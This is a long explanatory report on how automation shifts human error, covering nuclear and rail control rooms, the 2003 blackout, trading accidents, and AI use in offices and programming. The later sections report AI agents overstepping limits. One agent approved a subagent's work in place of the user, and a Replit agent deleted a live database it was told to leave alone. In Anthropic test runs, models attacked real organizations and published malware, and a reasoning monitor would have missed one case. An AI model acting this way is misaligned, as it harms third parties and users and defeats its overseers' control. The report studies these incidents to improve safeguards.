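- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own complaints, which fitted the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare good days with bad ones.

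The objection about sample size is serious. When eight crews each try two versions of a system, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions. Smaller effects could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, but that figure depends on the effect size they assumed.

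Repetition could also have hidden an effect. People tend to handle the first failure of an automated system worst, because they aren't expecting it, and these crews faced a stuck valve in every session. But some crews never found the solution, and others were slow to use it again.

The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks. When the valve failed to close, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, so the automation could not go on. From the crew's point of view, it had stopped helping at the moment they had a problem to solve. Jamieson and Skraaning developed this argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which used three aviation incidents to show that the usual definition of automation failure was too narrow. They proposed distinguishing between these kinds of failure:

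- Elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks, for example because it loses power or has a programming error.
- Systemic failures, in which the automation does what its designers intended but with bad data, or in a situation they did not plan for.
- Breakdowns between people and automation, in which the system has a hidden mode or gives misleading support.

The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam was a systemic failure. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground while it was still several hundred metres up, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it should during a landing. The pilots noticed the loss of speed too late, and nine people died. The throttle's response would not count as a failure under a definition that includes only faults inside the automation.

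Many of AI assistants' bad outputs also come from bad inputs. A pension assistant may calculate correctly but use last year's rate table, and the clerk then has to notice that the letter is wrong. Experiments that simply switch the automation off don't test whether people notice such errors, since everyone can see that it has stopped.

Critics complained that the 2024 categories overlap and that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to each one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had only wanted to help researchers design more realistic experiments. The lumberjack effect still has reasonable support for simple tasks and novices, but the evidence is unclear for experts in complex control rooms. The Halden results make a large, universal effect unlikely, but a modest effect is still possible, as is a large one when the automation gives wrong advice.

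### Rail signallers in London

A British experiment included the routine measure that Halden lacked. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had six signallers from a large London signal box each run the same simulated section of railway in three ways. In the manual condition, the signaller set the route for every train. In the middle condition, the system sent trains along fixed paths the signaller had set up. In the most automated condition, the system chose routes using the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. All six had worked at the signal box for at least five years and knew the automation from their daily work.

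Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signallers had to send trains around it. Every two minutes they rated their workload from 1 to 9, and at the end the simulator scored how well the trains had kept to the timetable.

| | Manual | Fixed paths | Full route setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
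| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Standard deviation of the scores, in points | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

With the most automated system, signallers had the lowest workload, even during the disruption, and the highest and most consistent scores. But their workload also rose most steeply with that system when the platform closed. They had spent much of the quiet period sitting back and watching, and now had to get involved quickly. They also had to place electronic reminders on the track to stop the automation from sending trains the wrong way. This task hardly exists when signallers set the routes by hand, and it creates a new opportunity for error.

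The simulator gave only one score for the whole half-hour, so Balfe and colleagues could not tell whether the automation helped or hurt performance after the closure. The higher scores may have come entirely from the first 15 minutes. The difference between the two automated systems was too small to be significant, and two signallers did better with fixed paths. The cheaper, simpler system may therefore provide most of the benefit.

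These conditions were favourable for a takeover. The signallers were experts, the problem was familiar, and someone told them about it immediately.

### The blackout of August 2003

Nobody told the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, that their alarms had stopped working on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. By the evening, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario had lost power. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout reconstructed these events:

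1. At about 12:15, software that the regional grid coordinator used to assess the state of the network gave a bad result. An analyst turned off its automatic runs while fixing the problem, then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. Because of this and a later data problem, the software was not fully working again until 16:04.
2. At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled. The operators received no more alarms and no warning that the alarms had stopped.
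3. At 14:41, the computer running the program failed, and a backup took over. The stalled program moved to the backup too, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
4. At 15:05, a high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and shut off, although it was carrying less than half the power it was rated for.
5. At 15:08, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main machine and thought they had solved the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not check with the operators.
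6. At 15:32 and 15:41, two more major lines touched trees and shut off. Power moved to the remaining lines and began to overload them.
7. Just before 16:06, another major line shut off, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

The operators worked for almost an hour and a half without realizing that their alarms had failed. They could have checked the status of individual lines on their screens, but nothing prompted them to. People at neighbouring organizations phoned about lines that had tripped, but the operators were slow to believe them because their own system showed no trouble. At about 15:42 they recognized that the computers were malfunctioning. The task force concluded that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

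Several people contributed to the blackout without touching the controls. FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from its lines. FirstEnergy's computer staff and the coordinator's analyst each made a mistake while repairing a monitoring tool. The analyst forgot a setting, a setup error that disabled a second check on the same network. Programmers had also left a latent condition in the alarm software, a rare timing bug that its supplier, General Electric, found only after a long search.

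Automation was not the only cause of the blackout, since the trees would have been a hazard with any alarm system. Without alarms, operators would probably miss more faults because they would have to watch a large network by eye. But having alarms gave the operators a reason not to look. Bainbridge had warned 20 years earlier that somebody must notice when an alarm fails, and no one at FirstEnergy was responsible for doing so.

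The blackout also shows that the lumberjack effect doesn't account for whether operators know the automation has failed. Alarms are a low degree of automation because they only gather information, and FirstEnergy's operators still made all the decisions. On the meta-analysis's scale, losing the alarms should have done less harm than losing a system that chose actions, but it did enormous harm because the alarms failed silently. The London signallers had far more automation, but they knew when they had to step in.

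A company can detect this kind of failure fairly cheaply by having the alarm program send a test signal every minute to a separate device that sounds if the signal stops. This would have caught the stall at 14:14, but it would not catch an alarm program running with the wrong limits.

### Too many alarms

Operators can also miss a fault because they get too many alarms. Engineers call this an alarm flood, often defined as more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. British safety investigators found that the plant's designers had classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the operators could not rely much on the labels to decide what to deal with first.

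An operator who misses the one important alarm among 275 commits an active failure. The latent condition behind it is that people added alarms one at a time, each perhaps sensible on its own, without considering what would happen if they all sounded together.

An obvious remedy is software that groups related alarms and hides the unimportant ones. An AI assistant might do this well, but it would partly bring back FirstEnergy's problem, because the operators' screen would look normal if the assistant wrongly hid an alarm. Designers have to choose between showing operators more alarms than they can read and trusting the software to decide which ones to hide.

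### AI assistants in control rooms

There is very little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how AI assistants affect operators' errors in nuclear or grid control rooms. The closest recent work concerns more conventional automation. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), written for the US nuclear regulator, reports two experiments in which participants followed simulated emergency procedures as part of a three-person crew. One experiment compared two kinds of automation, one that acted only if the operator agreed and one that acted unless the operator objected.

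The second arrangement, which is more automated, sometimes led to faster responses but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, operators felt more rushed and reported a higher workload, particularly on simpler tasks. One possible reason is that an operator who can only object has to check each action before the machine carries it out, whereas an operator who must agree can make the machine wait. Operators' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

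AI assistants differ from these procedure systems in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. They can explain a recommendation and answer questions, which might help a crew that has lost track of events. They can also give wrong answers that are fluent and plausible, whereas the procedure system at Halden stopped. Neither the Halden experiment nor the rail study tested what experts do when the automation confidently recommends the wrong action, so their reassuring results do not carry over to that case.

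A good test would need many crews, because only a crew's first encounter with bad advice is a real surprise, so each crew can provide just one observation. Suppose 20% of crews mishandle a fault when they work without an assistant, and 50% do so when an assistant gives them wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference, researchers would need about 39 crews in each group, or 78 in all, compared with the eight at Halden.

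## What has automated trading done to human error in finance?

FirstEnergy's operators had almost an hour and a half to notice the frozen alarms. Trading software can ruin a company in half that time. It determines when and where to buy and sell, using rules people wrote or strategies learned from data, and the fastest systems react to a price change in millionths of a second. People have little influence while it runs, so they mostly make their mistakes beforehand, when they write the software, install it and set its limits, or later, when they try to stop it. Most of the evidence comes from regulators' investigations of accidents, which trace errors in unusual detail but leave out the days when nothing went wrong.

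### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traced the causes to 2003 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

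The software that failed was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough. A yes-or-no flag on an order switched the function on.

| When | What people did | Where the error entered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers | Maintenance |
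| 2005 | Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop | Maintenance |
| 2012 | Knight wrote a new function for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused Power Peg's flag to switch it on | Design |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no rule required a second person to check | Setup |
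| 1 August, from 8:01 | Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them | Monitoring |
| 1 August, after 9:30 | Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers | Takeover |

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. When staff removed the new code from the other seven, those servers began to do the same. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

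The missed server would have done little damage if Knight had deleted Power Peg years earlier. A limit on what the router could send would also have reduced the damage. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

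The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It probably could have, but it would have protected Knight only against this particular mistake. Knight had made similarly narrow repairs before. In October 2011, one of its desks went on using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to the drill's checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would have caught the 2012 fault whatever its cause.

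Knight had also reviewed its controls to comply with a new SEC rule. Staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so the review could not reveal which controls were missing.

### Can a careful firm avoid this?

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies.

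They argued that automated markets are complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The same share trades on several exchanges, and algorithms spread price changes between them within milliseconds, leaving people no time to step in. Systems run by thousands of traders also react to one another's orders, so even simple algorithms can produce results nobody expected.

Tyler Capital tried to run itself as a high-reliability organization. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to its main market in Chicago. The network provider had laid them far apart so that one accident would not break both. Tyler's system kept trading because its server was next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. They still had a slightly slower tool from the exchange, but the head of trading decided it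 was not good enough and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. When the cables were working again about 12 hours later, staff checked every order, and they later reviewed how well they had responded.

Trading firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money, but Tyler used one when it had lost only some of its ability to monitor. The next year, it hired a law firm to help simulate a disaster, followed by a mock court case. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the simulated disaster possible, and afterwards strengthened some monitoring procedures.

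Min and Borch pointed out that Tyler still took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. Tyler would probably have responded faster to a serious fault, but Knight's disaster lasted only 45 minutes. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, a 30-minute response would have prevented only a third of them. Even a well-organized firm therefore needs automatic controls when its software is this fast.

Tyler regarded itself as a leader in managing risk and agreed to be named. Min and Borch checked what its staff told them against internal documents and their own observations, and were convinced that the firm took managing risk seriously. But, like the researchers who studied aircraft carriers, they did not compare its record with those of less careful organizations.

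### The Flash Crash

Min and Borch also argued that precautions which protect one firm can make a market-wide crash worse. Their main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones share index dropped by nearly 1,000 points that day and closed down 348, MarketWatch reported in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what the SEC and the futures regulator found. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm with no limit on price or time, so the sale went through much faster than people might have expected. Buyers were already scarce. Offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to about 1,000 a few minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

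The fall spread to individual shares, and many firms that normally buy when others sell withdrew from the market. They told the SEC's investigators that they had reached their own limits on risk or losses, or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point, and Berman noted that there was not $25 million available in the whole market to buy them. A minute later they were down 36%, and within five minutes they had risen by more than a quarter. Some other shares sold for a penny. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) reports that exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

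These withdrawals are hard to call errors, because a firm that suspects its data is wrong should stop trading. The harm came from many firms withdrawing at slightly different times. Berman compared this to a stadium, where everyone can see if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. Automatic orders to sell once a price falls to a set level have a similar effect, because each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

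Researchers disagree about how much bad data contributed. For some shares, the New York Stock Exchange's public price feed ran more than 20 seconds late. Berman played down the delay because most of the firms that withdrew traded on faster private feeds. Min and Borch cite later work that disputes his view. Firms use the public feed to check the private ones, so a mismatch could shut down a system even if it never traded on the slow data. This explanation is plausible and fits the doubts about prices that firms described to the SEC.

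Some safeguards worked much better than others that afternoon. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The pause probably contributed to the recovery, because the company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported. Prices did not fall far enough to trigger the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole stock market. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in some shares, but other exchanges carried on, and Min and Borch judged that the slowdown had no calming effect.

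### Two mistakes at Citigroup

The people in these accidents had little chance to review anything before it happened, but in two expensive accidents at Citigroup, an American bank, people did check first.

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to the cosmetics firm Revlon. Some of the lenders were exchanging their loans for new ones. The bank's software could process the exchange only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirected the repayment to an internal account. Redirecting it required changing three fields on the screen, but staff changed only one, and Citibank wired out about $894 million of its own money.

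The trial court found that one person entered the payment, a colleague checked it, and a manager gave final approval, all believing that changing one field was enough. Because they shared this belief, the second and third checks added almost no protection, and a fourth person who believed the same thing would not have helped. The software's warning that money was about to leave the bank could not alert them to the mistake, because the interest was supposed to leave and they would have expected the same warning if they had filled in the form correctly.

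Citibank noticed the error the next day and recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022). In 2021, the trial judge ruled that the other lenders could keep the remaining $500 million or so. That ruling was overturned, and Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

The other accident took place in London on 2 May 2022, a public holiday. A trader wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024):

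| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The trader looked at one of the fields showing the total value | It showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected |
| A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling | The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden |
| Automatic limits that traders could not override | They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| A final pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
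| Automatic checks in the trading system | They blocked or suspended 249 orders worth about $170 billion |
| Two teams monitored trading | Neither alerted the trader |
| The trader looked at a separate risk screen 11 minutes after placing the order | The trader saw that something was wrong, found the mistake and cancelled the orders |

The value in the first row was wrong because a price feed was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing price and multiplied it by 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

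The monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. While the market fell, the covering team was phoning trading desks and reading the news to find out why. Another team's software hid 226 of the 234 suspensions it should have shown, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

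By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and European share prices had briefly dropped by about 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The shares sold were only 0.3% of the original $444 billion, but this figure makes the automatic checks look more effective than they were, because the market could not have absorbed most of the orders and the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day.

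The two accidents call for different remedies. The London trader could have discovered the mistake by reading any of several numbers more carefully, so fewer and clearer warnings might have helped. In the Revlon case, the reviewers could have read the form carefully and still approved it, because they misunderstood what it would do. They needed a screen that showed how much money would leave the bank, or software that could exchange a loan without processing the exchange as a repayment.

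### Safeguards that do not wait for a reviewer

A pre-trade limit is a maximum that software applies to an order before it leaves the firm. Citigroup's London desk had a limit for each share in a basket of shares but none for the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had limited whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that New York's limit would have stopped all of the London orders.

Limits create a new source of error, because somebody has to set them. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, it raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the 2022 accident. Limits also miss any mistake too small to reach the threshold. After the accident, Citigroup capped the total for a collection of shares at $4 billion. A trader who meant to sell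 $58 million and entered 60 times that amount would still be under the cap, although limits on individual shares might catch some of the orders.

Staff can also make a mistake while responding to a limit. In 2018, an exchange rejected two linked Citigroup orders, one to buy 3.5 million shares in a company and one to sell the same number, because each was too large. Staff handling the rejections noticed only the buy order. They split it in two and resubmitted it, and the first part went through without the linked sell order. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

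A kill switch can halt trading even when nobody foresaw the fault, but someone must decide to use it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Firms can instead have software stop trading automatically once losses reach a set level. Some of Knight's trading strategies had this protection, but the router did not.

Gradual scaling means starting a new strategy with small sums and increasing them as the results come in. Min and Borch found this common among the firms they interviewed. It limits the damage from errors that testing missed, but only if the early stages involve real trading. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the staged installation gave Knight no experience of running the code on a small number of real orders.

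After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced a circuit breaker that pauses trading in a share on every exchange at once. The pause lasts a few minutes and starts if the share's price moves by 10% within five minutes. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that this would give buyers and sellers time. A common pause also avoids the situation in Berman's comparison, where only part of a stadium is standing, but it doesn't help the firm that sent the bad order.

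Min and Borch suggested requiring market makers, firms that exchanges reward for keeping offers to buy and sell in the market, to continue trading in a crisis. At the London Stock Exchange, market makers in derivatives had to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Min and Borch acknowledged that a stricter duty would conflict with the kill switch, because a firm that cannot trust its system should not have to keep trading.

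### Are there fewer errors overall?

Automation must have removed many errors, since people no longer shout most orders across a trading floor or write them on slips. It is hard to say how many, because the investigations of Knight and Citigroup give no error rate for trading by hand, and the volume of trading has changed too much to simply compare totals. In 1968, when about 13 million shares traded on an average day, the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for months so that clerks could catch up with the paperwork. Knight's router traded 30 times as many shares by mistake in 45 minutes. Clerks working by hand could not process modern volumes.

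Whether automation reduces a broker's average losses depends on how often it causes large accidents. Suppose a broker's staff lost $100,000 every trading day through slips such as mistyped prices, and automation eliminated all of them. An accident like Knight's would cancel about 18 years of these savings, so automation would reduce average losses if such accidents happened to a broker less than once in that time. But a broker can survive losing $100,000 a day if it earns more than that, while Knight could not recover from its accident and soon merged with a competitor.

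The Flash Crash is harder to fit into this kind of calculation because many of the firms involved followed their own rules. A regulator who added up each firm's errors from that afternoon would have missed much of what went wrong.

Regulators have a similar worry about AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few models, a weakness in one could lead them all to misjudge the same risk. It also warned that AI could lead firms to hold similar investments and react alike in a crisis. The committee was describing a possible danger, not reporting observed errors. A bank could not detect this danger by testing its own system, because even a system that rarely makes mistakes could make them at the same time as other firms' systems.

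## Where do mistakes enter when office staff and programmers use AI?

Few people investigate when an office worker sends out a wrong report or a programmer breaks a website, whereas regulators reconstruct the worst banking accidents in detail. The evidence on AI assistants in ordinary organizations comes mostly from news reports, interviews, court judgments and figures that software companies collect. These sources are more useful for finding where people go wrong than for measuring how often they do.

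### Tracing incidents to their source

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to trace failures back to the design of the AI. They took 1,256 incidents from a public database, which relies mostly on news reports, and had GPT-5 pick out the 286 that happened at work. They could match 214 of these to tasks in a survey, such as gathering legal research. For each task, workers had rated what an AI doing it should be like on 12 scales, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable.

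GPT-5 then read the news reports and judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of the traits workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened without this mismatch. By its assessment, a mismatch contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, which the paper reports as 83%. The researchers also surveyed 197 developers, and attributed a mismatch to developers' choices if the developers preferred a trait that the workers did not want. The paper reports that this was true of 74% of mismatched tasks, although its counts, 293 out of 378, come to 78%.

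The 83% figure doesn't establish how many workplace errors design causes. In the most common mismatch, which appeared in 59% of the mismatched tasks, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". An assistant that invents a court case is imprecise by definition, so much of the 83% just means that the AI got something wrong. The 12 scales also describe only the AI, so a person's failure to check its output can't be counted as a cause. The paper found mismatches behind 97% of the legal incidents, many of which a lawyer could have prevented by looking up a citation.

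The 74% is weaker still, because the developers in the survey had not built the systems that failed. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers, for example, ended drivers' contracts based largely on punctuality, with little human feedback and no allowance for traffic or weather. The paper links this to developers who value speed over explanation. But somebody at Amazon also made the setup decision to let the software dismiss people with hardly any review.

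Like Kroll and colleagues, who studied only disasters, the researchers did not look at systems that never caused an incident. Reporters also rarely cover small everyday mistakes. The researchers checked two of GPT-5's three tasks by reading its answers and saying whether they agreed, which probably produced more agreement than judging the incidents without seeing those answers. The study gives some reason to look at design, but it doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to designers, managers or users.

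### The task

Sometimes the user's request is the mistake, and the AI does what it was asked. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Checking the statement for factual errors would not have solved the problem, because even an accurate statement written to that brief would have been improper.

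More often, the request leaves something out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents that write code. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and most worked for companies with generous budgets, so other programmers may well have more trouble.

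They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One felt silly telling an agent to use the programming language Python, which seemed obvious. Another said that an agent asked for a route from X to Y with a break at T might write a program that always stops at T, when a good programmer would add a setting for how long to stop. A third let an agent work alone on a large project and found that it made an important technical decision in one part, then a different one hours later.

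Many programmers wrote a plan with the agent before it started, and cut the work into small pieces that they could test separately. This prevents some misunderstandings and makes the remaining ones easier to find. But if the programmer gets the plan wrong, the same mistake may appear in every piece.

### Setup and permissions

One programmer in the study kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file of standing instructions. A third used the default settings and had not looked into changing them. A fourth used an agent that another team had configured, and did not choose which model it ran on. The fourth programmer was still responsible for the code, but a setup error by the other team could have affected all of it.

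Telling an agent not to do something is also much weaker than making it unable to do it. Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software engineers, describes a user who asked an agent to change a phrase but to confirm with them first. The agent gave the job to a second agent, then approved that agent's work in the user's place. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no more changes. The agents were at fault in both cases, but they could do this only because somebody had given them the power to. A confirmation screen like the one Bianchi and colleagues suggested does not depend on the agent following instructions.

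### A security test with an open door

The best-documented setup error of 2026 happened at the AI company Anthropic, which tests how well its models can break into computers. The tests give the models fictional targets on a network that is supposed to have no internet connection. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems.

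An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company checked the connection, which would have revealed the problem. The victims did not raise the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August, in records that the first search had missed.

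The three models in the first report behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model continued the attack in all four of its runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems then installed. Its reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated.
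- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incident was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it changed its mind in September. For the second assessment, it restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that got in the way of the task and had acted recklessly. It also regretted taking the models' statements about what they believed at face value. Even the research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

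The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with one supplier rather than four separate failures by models. That is right about how they began, since Anthropic itself believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But while the setup error made the damage possible, the extent of the damage depended on the model. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The same human mistake would therefore be expected to cause more harm with some models than with others, although models may behave differently outside a simulation.

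According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every test and to use software that monitors each run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds. It also wants them to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because an instruction still applies when somebody makes a setup error, whereas a claim becomes false, and a model that believes it may misread everything it finds.

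Extra checks could have failed too. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Human reviewers elsewhere in the company had made a similar mistake when they dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

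### Reviewing an agent's code

The programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. They mostly reviewed its code afterwards, some of them thoroughly. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing how the code worked. But reading unfamiliar code is slow. Another programmer spent quite a while working out where to make a tiny change, such as to a font size. Each correction also needs its own review, since an agent that fixes one thing may change something else.

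Many of them used shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan instead of its code. This works only if the agent followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

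The last programmer did everything a human-review rule might require but still could not have recognized many of the possible mistakes. Another programmer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different AI models often make the same errors.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are probably right that nobody can read everything a fast agent writes, but an organization can choose to have its agents write less. At the time of the interviews, these programmers also gave agents fairly small tasks. With longer tasks, a programmer who reviews only at the end has more code to read and has seen less of how the agent produced it.

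### Do more defects get through?

According to the study's literature review, organizations using one coding agent merged 26% more changes into their software. This figure doesn't show how many of those changes were faulty.

The analytics company Faros AI analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes, and the number of bugs per developer was 9% higher. If these figures apply to the same developers, there were about 10% fewer bugs per task and 45% fewer per change. Whether AI seems to have made things worse therefore depends on whether a manager counts bugs or divides them by the work done. The total number of serious bugs that reach customers probably matters more to them than the number per task or per change. The teams were not chosen at random, so better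 or busier teams may have adopted AI sooner.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, used that tool to count problems in 470 changes to open-source projects in December 2025. It found about 1.7 times as many in changes written with AI as in those written without it. These were errors in drafts under review, and some may never have reached users.

There is less evidence on outages. The nearest measure is a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by Google's DORA research group, which linked greater use of AI both to faster delivery and to more instability, meaning releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. Reed describes how this can happen. A company ran two versions of a service, and one lacked code for handling an unusual case, which caused an incident. Engineers had an AI copy the missing code from the other version, and its work caused a second incident. This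 is only one anecdote, and engineers who copy code by hand under pressure also cause second incidents.

These figures all come from 2025 or earlier. The agents have improved a great deal since then, so they may now produce fewer faults per change.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to stand behind what they file, so court filings are a good test of whether a signature means that somebody checked. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that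 year. By mid-November 2026 it held more than 2,000, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so the total greatly overstates how often professionals do this. The total is also small compared with the number of lawsuits, as Social Science Space pointed out when the count was 719. Courts will have missed some fabrications, and part of the growth may come from judges now knowing to look for them. The database therefore cannot show how often lawyers make errors, with or without AI.

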